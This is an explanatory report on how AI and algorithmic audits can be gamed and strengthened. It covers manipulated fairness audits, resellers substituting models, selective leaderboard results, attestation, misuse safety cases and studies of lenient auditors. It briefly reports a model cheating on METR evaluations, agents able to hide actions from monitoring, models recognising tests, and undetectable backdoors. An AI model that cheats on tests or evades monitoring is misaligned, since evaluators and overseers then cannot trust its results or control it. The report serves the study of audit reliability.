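In the lender example, the width of this range is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8, or 180 points, from 90 points in favour of men to 90 in favour of women. A cleverer auditor could check 50 men whom the tested model rejects and 50 women whom it approves. That would limit the gap in favour of men to 80 points but allow a gap of 100 points in favour of women, so the range would still be 180 points.

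Experiments on three datasets agreed with the theorem. The researchers tested linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees in 500 configurations, with an audit covering 10% of the data. More flexible models left more room for manipulation, and on two of the datasets the most flexible left almost the whole range open to it. The researchers did not test language models, which are far more flexible than any of these.

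Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a company can always widen the gap without being caught. If the company wants to change its answers for N people, the auditor can check B people, and the larger group has s members, the company can widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s. The lender wants to change 500 answers and the larger group has 500 members, so with an audit of 100 people it can still widen the gap by at least (500 − 100)/500, or 80 percentage points. In experiments with real classifiers, companies achieved less than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced the manipulation further but did not eliminate it.

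The theorems describe the worst a company could do while staying consistent with its audited answers, which usually goes well beyond what it would want to do. A lender that approved 95% of men and 5% of women, for example, would soon face complaints and lose money on many of the loans.

An auditor can use its own data to help detect manipulation. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider an auditor who already knows the right answers to the audit questions. A company that alters its answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong, so an unusually high error rate is a sign of manipulation. This works only if the auditor keeps the data private, because a company that knows what the auditor expects can choose answers that look both fair and accurate.

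Even when the audit used private data, companies in the simulations could hide differences of 10 to 20 points between groups. When the task was to tell whether a person in a photograph was smiling, the difference they could hide shrank towards zero as the audit grew to 5,000 queries. On the other tasks, they could still hide some of the difference. Even models that haven't been manipulated make many mistakes on hard tasks, so a few extra ones don't stand out.

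### Whether users get the model that was tested

Most programs that use a language model reach it through an API, an interface that takes a request and returns a reply. The customer sees the name of a model but can't tell which model produced the reply. A provider can save money by using a smaller model, or by compressing the named one by storing its weights less precisely.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that some unofficial resellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. These resellers offer models like GPT-5 and Gemini at lower prices or in countries where the developers don't sell them. The team identified 17 resellers used in 187 academic papers and tested 24 model connections at three of them. They sent each connection specially written prompts and compared the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed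 this check, and another three differed substantially from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues say that a match with another model supports the claim that a reseller substituted it, but does not prove the substitution or show that the reseller intended to deceive anyone. They do not extend the result to the other 14 services, and it is not evidence that leading developers substitute models. But harmfulness scores measured through the resellers ranged from well below the official model's to nearly twice as high, so someone who tests a model through a reseller may publish a safety result about a different model.

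Detecting substitution from replies alone is difficult. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several methods:

- They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its compressed version. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.
- They asked models to identify themselves. A hidden instruction to claim another name usually defeated this.
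- They compared the statistics of many replies. When only 20% of the replies came from the compressed model, the test was no better than chance.
- They set two small models to pick the likeliest next word every time and compared several providers' replies with those of their own copies. Across 100 prompts the replies never matched exactly, probably because hardware and software differ, so a mismatch proves nothing.

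The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are more revealing, but a provider can stop disclosing them. The provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a better test. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how unlikely each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all the replies somewhat more or less likely, so the method first corrects for a shift in the whole batch. It then counts the replies that are still very unlikely and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

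The test takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time for each of 26 apparently honest services. In 13 of 16 simulated cases where another model wrote 10% of the replies, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary settings, the test never detected it at 10% of replies and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use the test on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

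### Choosing which result to publish

A developer can also mislead people while serving exactly the model it tested. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period the paper covers.

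Its simulations suggest that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points. On the Elo scale that such rankings use, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival. The researchers also entered several versions of their own in the real Arena and found that a company can gain from doing so even if the versions are identical.

Identical models get different scores because each score depends on a limited number of votes. If the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of ten identical models will score about 23 points too high on average. If the versions differ, choosing the best one raises the score further, and some of that gain may be real. But the ranking is unfair to a competitor that entered only once. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that models can become over-adapted to the formats and subjects popular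 on the Arena, so a higher score may be a poor guide to performance in other uses.

As in the earlier red-team example, only someone who can see the record of every test can correct for selective reporting.

### When the model cheats

Sometimes the model cheats on the test without help from its developer. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in partnership with OpenAI, partly to estimate the model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

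An invented example shows how scoring can make such a large difference. A model honestly completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks, and cheats on another 20% of the eight-hour ones. The evaluator fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the success rates, with task length on a logarithmic scale, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If cheating counts as failure, this length is about 13 hours. If it counts as success, the rate on eight-hour tasks rises to 80%, so the curve falls much more slowly and doesn't reach 50% until about 280 hours, far beyond the longest task in the test.

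When a model cheats on a task, it isn't clear whether to score the run as a failure or a success. The model might have been able to do the task honestly, so scoring a failure may understate its ability, but scoring a success gives it credit for work it did not do. The cheating is itself a finding. A month later, copies of the same model took part in the Hugging Face breach.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. The result would then be misleading even if the developer were honest and the model did not cheat.

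### Testing without warning

The simplest remedy is to test the system that customers use, from ordinary accounts and without notice. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers a company gives through its official audit channel with answers from an independent source. An auditor who relies on the official channel alone can't detect manipulated answers. On a standard dataset about US adults, an auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for cross-checking detected the manipulation 70% of the time, despite having to guess people's gender from their names with 94.2% accuracy.

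An unannounced test does not work if the company recognises the auditor's accounts. Testing also has to continue after the main audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend automatic monitoring of fast-changing parts such as API behaviour, and want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A finding about a model's refusals would then expire when the developer replaced the model, even if the certificate was not due to expire for months.

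### Hiding the questions

A company that recognises the audit questions can pass by changing very few answers. Suppose an auditor checks a lender's decisions on 200 men and 200 women and finds an approval gap one percentage point over the permitted limit. Godinot and colleagues calculate in their 2026 paper that changing two answers is enough for the lender to pass.

An auditor can try to catch this by planting canaries, which are questions to which it already knows the real model's answers, perhaps from the public service. If the company changes m of n answers, and each of k canaries has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching a change is

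1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

With two changes in 400 answers, five canaries and q = 0.8, the chance is only 2%. Fifty canaries would raise it to 18%.

Godinot and colleagues propose to hide the audit questions among many others:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that prevents it from changing the answers later.
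3. The auditor looks up the answers to a random selection, using a technique called private information retrieval that conceals which ones it has looked up.

With 2,000 candidates, of which the auditor checks 400, the paper's theorem implies that the lender could pass 95% of the time by changing about 220 answers. Five canaries would catch those changes 37% of the time. The paper treats 220 as the fewest answers the lender must change, but the proof shows only that changing that many is enough. If approval rates are near 50%, a normal approximation suggests that about 85 changes would be enough, and five canaries would catch those 16% of the time, still eight times the original chance.

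The lookups are quick, taking about a millisecond each when the stored answers fill 128 kilobytes and 3.6 seconds when they fill 8 gigabytes. But the company has to answer every candidate question, which would take more computation for a language model's long replies than for a lender's yes or no. A company could also answer the whole set with a better-behaved model than the one it serves to customers, and only the canaries would reveal this.

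Secret test sets offer similar protection, since developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But if the auditor sends the questions to the developer's servers, the developer can record them, so the auditor has to keep writing new ones. Readers of the audit also can't inspect secret questions, so they have to trust the auditor's judgment of their quality.

### Proving which model ran

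Special hardware can provide evidence of which model produced an answer. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects the programs and data inside it from outside interference. In a process called attestation, the chip computes and signs a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the software or the model's weights changes. A customer can then compare this hash with the one the auditor recorded for the tested model. An auditor could also run the test inside such hardware, so that the developer never saw the questions and the auditor never saw the weights.

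Cai and colleagues measured the cost for Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

| | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the start of a reply, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the start of a reply, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

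A busy provider would care most about the last row, where the loss is small. The larger obstacle is that providers must agree to install the system. Outsiders must be able to inspect the software that runs the model, because a hash is only useful to someone who knows what it stands for. Everyone must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

Zero-knowledge proofs replace that trust with a mathematical proof. The developer publishes a code that commits it to particular weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights gave the stated result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. According to Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) designed a protocol of this kind, ZkAudit, for audits that reveal neither the model nor the data. Franzese and colleagues (2025) use such proofs to check fairness on the data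 a model receives in use, which would address a switch made after the audit. But Cai and colleagues say that zero-knowledge proofs still require substantial extra computation for large language models, so they regard attestation as more promising.

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can establish which model produced a result, but not whether the test was good. The developer may have trained the model on the test questions, or tested ten models and published one score. Attestation also wouldn't reveal an undetectable backdoor of the kind described earlier, because the backdoor would be part of the attested model. Brundage and colleagues say that only AAL-4, their highest assurance level, could rule out significant deception by the company, and that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, attestation could have confirmed that the right model produced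 every run, but METR would still have had to decide how to score the cheating.

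## How test results are turned into a claim of safety

Even an honestly reported test result isn't enough to show whether a system is safe to release. For example, nobody in Anthropic's bounty found a universal jailbreak for the final version of its filter. Whether that makes the system safe enough to release depends on how long real attackers would persist, what harm they could do with the answers, and how quickly Anthropic would fix a flaw found later. A safety case sets out this reasoning so that others can check it.

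*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. To make one, the developer starts with a top claim, divides it into smaller claims that people can check, and gives evidence for each. A critic looks for doubts that would defeat a smaller claim, because the top claim would then lose its support.

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing the harm in question, in which case its safeguards don't matter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that once the model is capable of causing the harm, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough, and that argument depends on robustness.

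Ordinary safety engineering offers limited help with that. According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), engineers state the conditions in which a system will operate and usually consider only its intended use. In the notation used earlier, they specify Q, the source of inputs in use, but not A, the changes an attacker can make.

### A published case for safeguards against misuse

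*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer's AI assistant. Three of the six researchers who wrote it were from UK AISI. Without safeguards, the assistant would give real help with some large-scale harm. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who each spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The top claim is that the assistant with safeguards adds no more than a threshold amount, T, to the harm expected from such people.

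The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters prompts and replies, checks users' identities and bans those who keep making suspicious requests. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours it retrains both the model and the filters on any new jailbreaks.

The table lists six of the claims that the top claim depends on. For each, it gives the evidence that Clymer and colleagues suggest and a doubt that would defeat the claim.

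| Claim | Evidence | Defeating doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of capability tests | The experts missed another route |
| The red team's test requests resemble what attackers would ask | Expert judgement | Attackers can manage with more innocent-looking requests |
| Red-teamers are at least as capable as the attackers | Relevant credentials, large rewards, no shares in the company | Someone more skilled publishes a jailbreak that novices can copy |
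| The model behaves in tests as it will in use | Models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing | The model recognises tests |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | A written policy | Staff miss the warning or managers ignore it |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written commitments, and no outsider who seems likely to remove them | The company drops them to save money |

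Red-team results bear directly on only a few of these claims. The case relies on expert judgement at seven points, including for every number in its estimate of harm.

### From red-team effort to expected harm

The developer first measures how much work the safeguards create for an attacker:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to harm.
2. Red-teamers try to get the guarded assistant to fulfil them. The developer scores each reply from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant) and plots each person's progress against time spent.
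3. The developer does not ban red-teamers during this test, because bans would interrupt the search. It records when a ban would have happened and adds the time that a separate team needed to get round the identity checks and open a new account.
4. The developer combines these curves into an estimate of E(r), the time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for r requests.

Filters that detect and block requests show up in this estimate as extra hours of searching. To convert time into harm, let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected harm per year is

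R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this once with p_none, the chance of success without the assistant, and once with p_post, the chance with the guarded assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds. If attackers make Q requests per unit of time when nothing stops them, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre is the chance of success with an unguarded assistant. Safeguards in this model never make success impossible. They make each level of progress take longer, and some attackers give up before they reach it.

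In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, 100 people each spend 100 days a year on an attempt, and each success does $10 million of damage. Without the assistant, each person has a 1% chance of success. With an unguarded assistant, each person would get one useful answer a day, worth 0.05 percentage points, for a 5% chance after 100 days.

The red team needs two extra days of work for each answer. The developer would ban an account after every four answers, and a new account takes four days to get, which adds another day per answer. An answer that took one day now takes four, so an attacker gets 25 answers in 100 days and has a 1.25% chance of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 1 to 1.25 a year, and the assistant adds $2.5 million of expected harm, well below the developer's threshold of $15 million.

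The safety case must also hold if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Attackers who finish 30 days after its publication will have worked for 70 days at the slow rate and 30 at the fast one, which gives them about a 2.4% chance of success. The added harm at that point is $13.8 million a year, so a repair within a month is just quick enough.

Now change one assumption. Suppose attackers can buy stolen accounts so cheaply and quickly that a ban costs them nothing.

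| | A ban costs four days | A ban costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Days per answer | 4 | 3 |
| Answers in 100 days | 25 | 33 |
| Each attacker's chance of success | 1.25% | 1.67% |
| Added harm per year | $2.5 million | $6.7 million |
| Yearly rate of added harm 30 days after a universal jailbreak | $13.8 million | $16.7 million |
| Time after the jailbreak until the rate reaches $15 million | 33 days | 25 days |

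Answers come only a third faster, but the added harm is 2.7 times as high because the model subtracts the harm attackers would have done anyway. A month-long repair is also now too slow, so the safety case fails even though the filters performed exactly as before.

Clymer and colleagues ran a fuller simulation with different example numbers, in which attackers begin at random times. The risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so their one-month repair period was short enough. They call the month an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need.

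They also say that this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests can do great harm, and leave fast-moving threats as an open question. Indirect prompt injection often moves that fast. The planted e-mail in the Atlas test did its damage as soon as the agent read it, so a promise to fix the flaw within a month would not have helped that user.

### How much confidence an audit supports

The developer writes the safety case, so readers also need to know how thoroughly anyone else has checked it. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are meant to tell them. Applied to a claim about safeguards, the levels would support roughly these conclusions:

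| Level | Scope and access | Reliance on the company's word | What an auditor could say about a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with limited confidential information | Heavy | These testers, with this much time, failed to break this version |
| AAL-2 | More of the company as a whole, with more confidential information | Less | The records contain no unpublished failures, and past repairs took as long as the company says |
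| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Little | The safeguards on internal and public models work as the company describes |
| AAL-4 | The same full range, with enough access to expose deception | None on any important point | The company did not hide a failed test or switch models afterwards |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. In a case like the one above, an AAL-1 auditor could repeat the red-team test but would mostly have to accept the company's account of how quickly it notices and repairs flaws, whereas an AAL-2 auditor could examine how the company handled the last flaw.

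A high assurance level indicates confidence in the auditor's findings, even if those findings are unfavorable. For example, an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a filter fails within ten minutes. Auditors would find it especially hard to rule out deception if a developer had planted one of the undetectable backdoors described earlier.

Giving auditors more access also exposes more confidential information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise anything too sensitive to share directly, but the auditor would have to trust the summary, as METR had to trust GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the Hugging Face transcripts.

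### Safety cases before training continues

Clymer and colleagues wrote about a product that the public would use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed an earlier check, that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI had already kept its largest planned run on hold in August while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs.

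The timing makes sense after the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise says that risks now emerge during development, and that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing them.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. For now it offers guidelines on what a case should cover. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of them. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which a run can't proceed. They should also use versions of the model taken from the training run to attack their own sandboxes, and store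 agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

The guidelines also say that several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

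The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. On 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release.

Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He has reason to doubt this, because the guidelines mostly list precautions, while a safety case also needs a stated level of acceptable risk and an argument that the precautions keep the risk below that level. Clymer and colleagues' example has both, although many of its numbers would be guesses. Mowshowitz would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped the attempt or the model abandoned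 it.

### Cases written to persuade

A company that wants to release a model will look for an argument that it is safe. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises proposals to let a company deploy a model only if outside auditors accept this argument, known as a safety case. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

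One response is to assign people to challenge the safety case. OpenAI's guidelines call for dissents and pre-mortems, exercises in which staff imagine that a project has failed and work out why. Some leaders also have vetoes, but all these people work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to choose their own measures and criteria rather than only check those the company chose. The embedded assessors at OpenAI could do some of this, though Apollo's four claims were fixed in advance.

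Challengers also need time. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. He says the company rushes from one launch to the next without taking enough care, and he blames its culture more than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Westover's other main objection is that a check before deployment may come too late, even if auditors judge every case correctly. He compares relying on one to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Someone could also steal a model or the methods behind it even if the company never deployed anything. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this objection by moving the check into training, but a case about a model's behaviour would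 not cover theft unless it also covered security. Westover would prefer immediate limits on AI development, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research.

### Probabilities that are guesses

The numbers in a safety case can look more exact than they are. In the illustrative example, the 1% chance of success without the assistant was not based on a test. If the true figure is 0.5%, the assistant adds $7.5 million of harm a year instead of $2.5 million, and 30 days after a universal jailbreak the rate is $18.8 million a year, which is over the threshold. Experts who overestimate what attackers can do unaided will make the assistant look safer than it is. A cautious estimate has to assume that unaided attackers are less capable, and it is easy to assume the opposite by mistake.

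Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their model's assumptions are false and that its parameters are highly uncertain. They recommend choosing values that overstate the danger, but warn that an overly cautious model will end up "crying wolf". They still think an uncertain model is generally better than none. The worked example gives this view some support, because it shows that the cost of a new account is worth measuring more carefully.

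Stating confidence in each claim separately also makes it harder for a long argument to seem stronger than it is. If each of the six claims in the earlier table independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 74%. The system might be safe even if one of them is false, but the developer would need a different argument to show it.

### Evidence that expires

A safety case can fail after a good audit because the attacks or the system have changed. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, using any jailbreaks it finds on social media and black markets. The red team's results are used to update the estimate of harm. If the estimate is rising towards the threshold, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

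Brundage and colleagues follow the same principle in proposing that audit findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold, which they say can happen within days or weeks. Besides continuous monitoring, they want periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. For the example assistant, the finding might lapse if the developer changed the model or a filter, if anyone needed less than two days to get each answer, or if a repair took longer than a month.

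Fixes also need to be checked. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after tightening security and having its own agents try to escape. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. A safety case that relied on the monitoring would have needed revision when the reviewers found the flaw, and would now depend on OpenAI's assurance that the patches work.

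Some of Clymer and colleagues' own evidence has become outdated in the same way. In May 2025, they argued that the tests could be trusted partly because the assistant could not cause large-scale harm on its own. A developer whose agents can break into other companies unprompted would have to show that again.

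## What field studies show about auditors

An audit is only useful if the auditor looks for problems and reports what it finds. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer one that does neither. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and measures air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, although the rules seemed strict in other respects. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

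Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, which means many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

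1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

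Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The table compares what auditors reported with what the colleges measured. The first row covers all pollutants and comes from the study's regression estimates. The second gives the share of airborne particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

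| | Old system, auditors | Old system, re-checks | New system, auditors | New system, re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, the share of readings reported as within the limit was 29 percentage points higher for auditors than for the colleges. The new system cut this gap to about 5 points. The old system's auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges did, which suggests that they often made up an inconspicuous number just below the limit instead of measuring.

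In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more pollution at plants under the new system, so better auditors did not cause the improvement.

A separate survey measured pollution at the plants again about six months after the last audits. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves it. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those high readings were genuine.

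Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times. Plants seem to have changed their behaviour in response to honest reports only where they expected the regulator to act on them.

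### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. The sample was too small to test random assignment, central payment, re-checks and bonuses separately. The new fee was also nearly twice the usual price, which could have had its own effect.

Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to its trend, when the accuracy bonus began. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the start of the second year.

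Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Their reasoning fits a simple inequality. Let g be what an auditor gains from a false report, through a bribe or repeat business. Let q be the chance that a re-check exposes the report, and F what the auditor then loses. A false report pays if

g > q × F

Random assignment reduces g, the auditor's gain from lying, because a plant can't reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Re-checks raise q, the chance that a lie is caught. A higher fee and a bonus for accuracy raise F, the amount the auditor loses if caught. If g is 5,000 rupees and F is 20,000, q has to be at least 25% to make lying unprofitable. If q is zero, no fee is high enough to deter lying, because the auditor gets paid whether or not it lies.

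3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but still had no on-site re-checks of auditors' work in 2019. Officials continued to examine the reports themselves. The state had therefore reduced g but done much less about q, and the experiment doesn't show that random assignment and fixed fees work without re-checks. Cost may have been an obstacle, though Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the full package cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

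They also caution that their results cover only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges doing the re-checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

### Credit ratings and breast implants

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade their safety. Scholl argues in the opinion piece *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that an agency that refused to give the top grade would lose the bank's business to a more compliant competitor. The US government had certified the agencies, but they still had an incentive to be lenient. A lenient agency gained business immediately (a large g in the inequality), while any penalty came years later and was too small to threaten its survival (a small F).

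Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that rated them for clients, and that the difference predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, so companies that bring an agency more business might also differ in other ways.

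The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows that an audit can fail even without evidence that the auditor was lenient to keep a client. PIP secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. European law required a notified body to check the company's quality system. Notified bodies are organisations, often private, that governments authorise to assess products. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, and PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

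TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

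TÜV Rheinland examined what the implant maker PIP chose to show it. Similarly, Japanese regulators searched Meta's advertisements after Meta had removed the scams they were likely to find. Purchase records might have exposed PIP, because a company that buys too little approved silicone can't be using it in all its implants. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit implant makers unannounced at least once every five years.

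The EU AI Act also relies on notified bodies to assess some high-risk systems, including certain AI in medical devices, so the PIP case is a relevant warning. However, PIP's fraud was much simpler to detect than a hidden weakness in a model, because a laboratory can identify the wrong silicone with certainty.

### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain software to score or screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The audit compares the software's results for people of different sexes and races. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination,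 but the city's law sets no minimum.

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for employers' audit reports and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Among 391 employers, they found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices, including 11 with both.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers software only if its output outweighs every other factor in a decision or overrules them, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or exempt from it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

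Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also identified an employer that had taken down a report with low ratios in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the software.

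An employer can have a financial reason to hide a bad result, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the maximum fine for a year of non-compliance, which is $547,500 by one estimate. The auditors in Gujarat gave the regulator false numbers, but in New York the public can be misled even when the auditor is honest, because the client decides whether anyone sees the audit.

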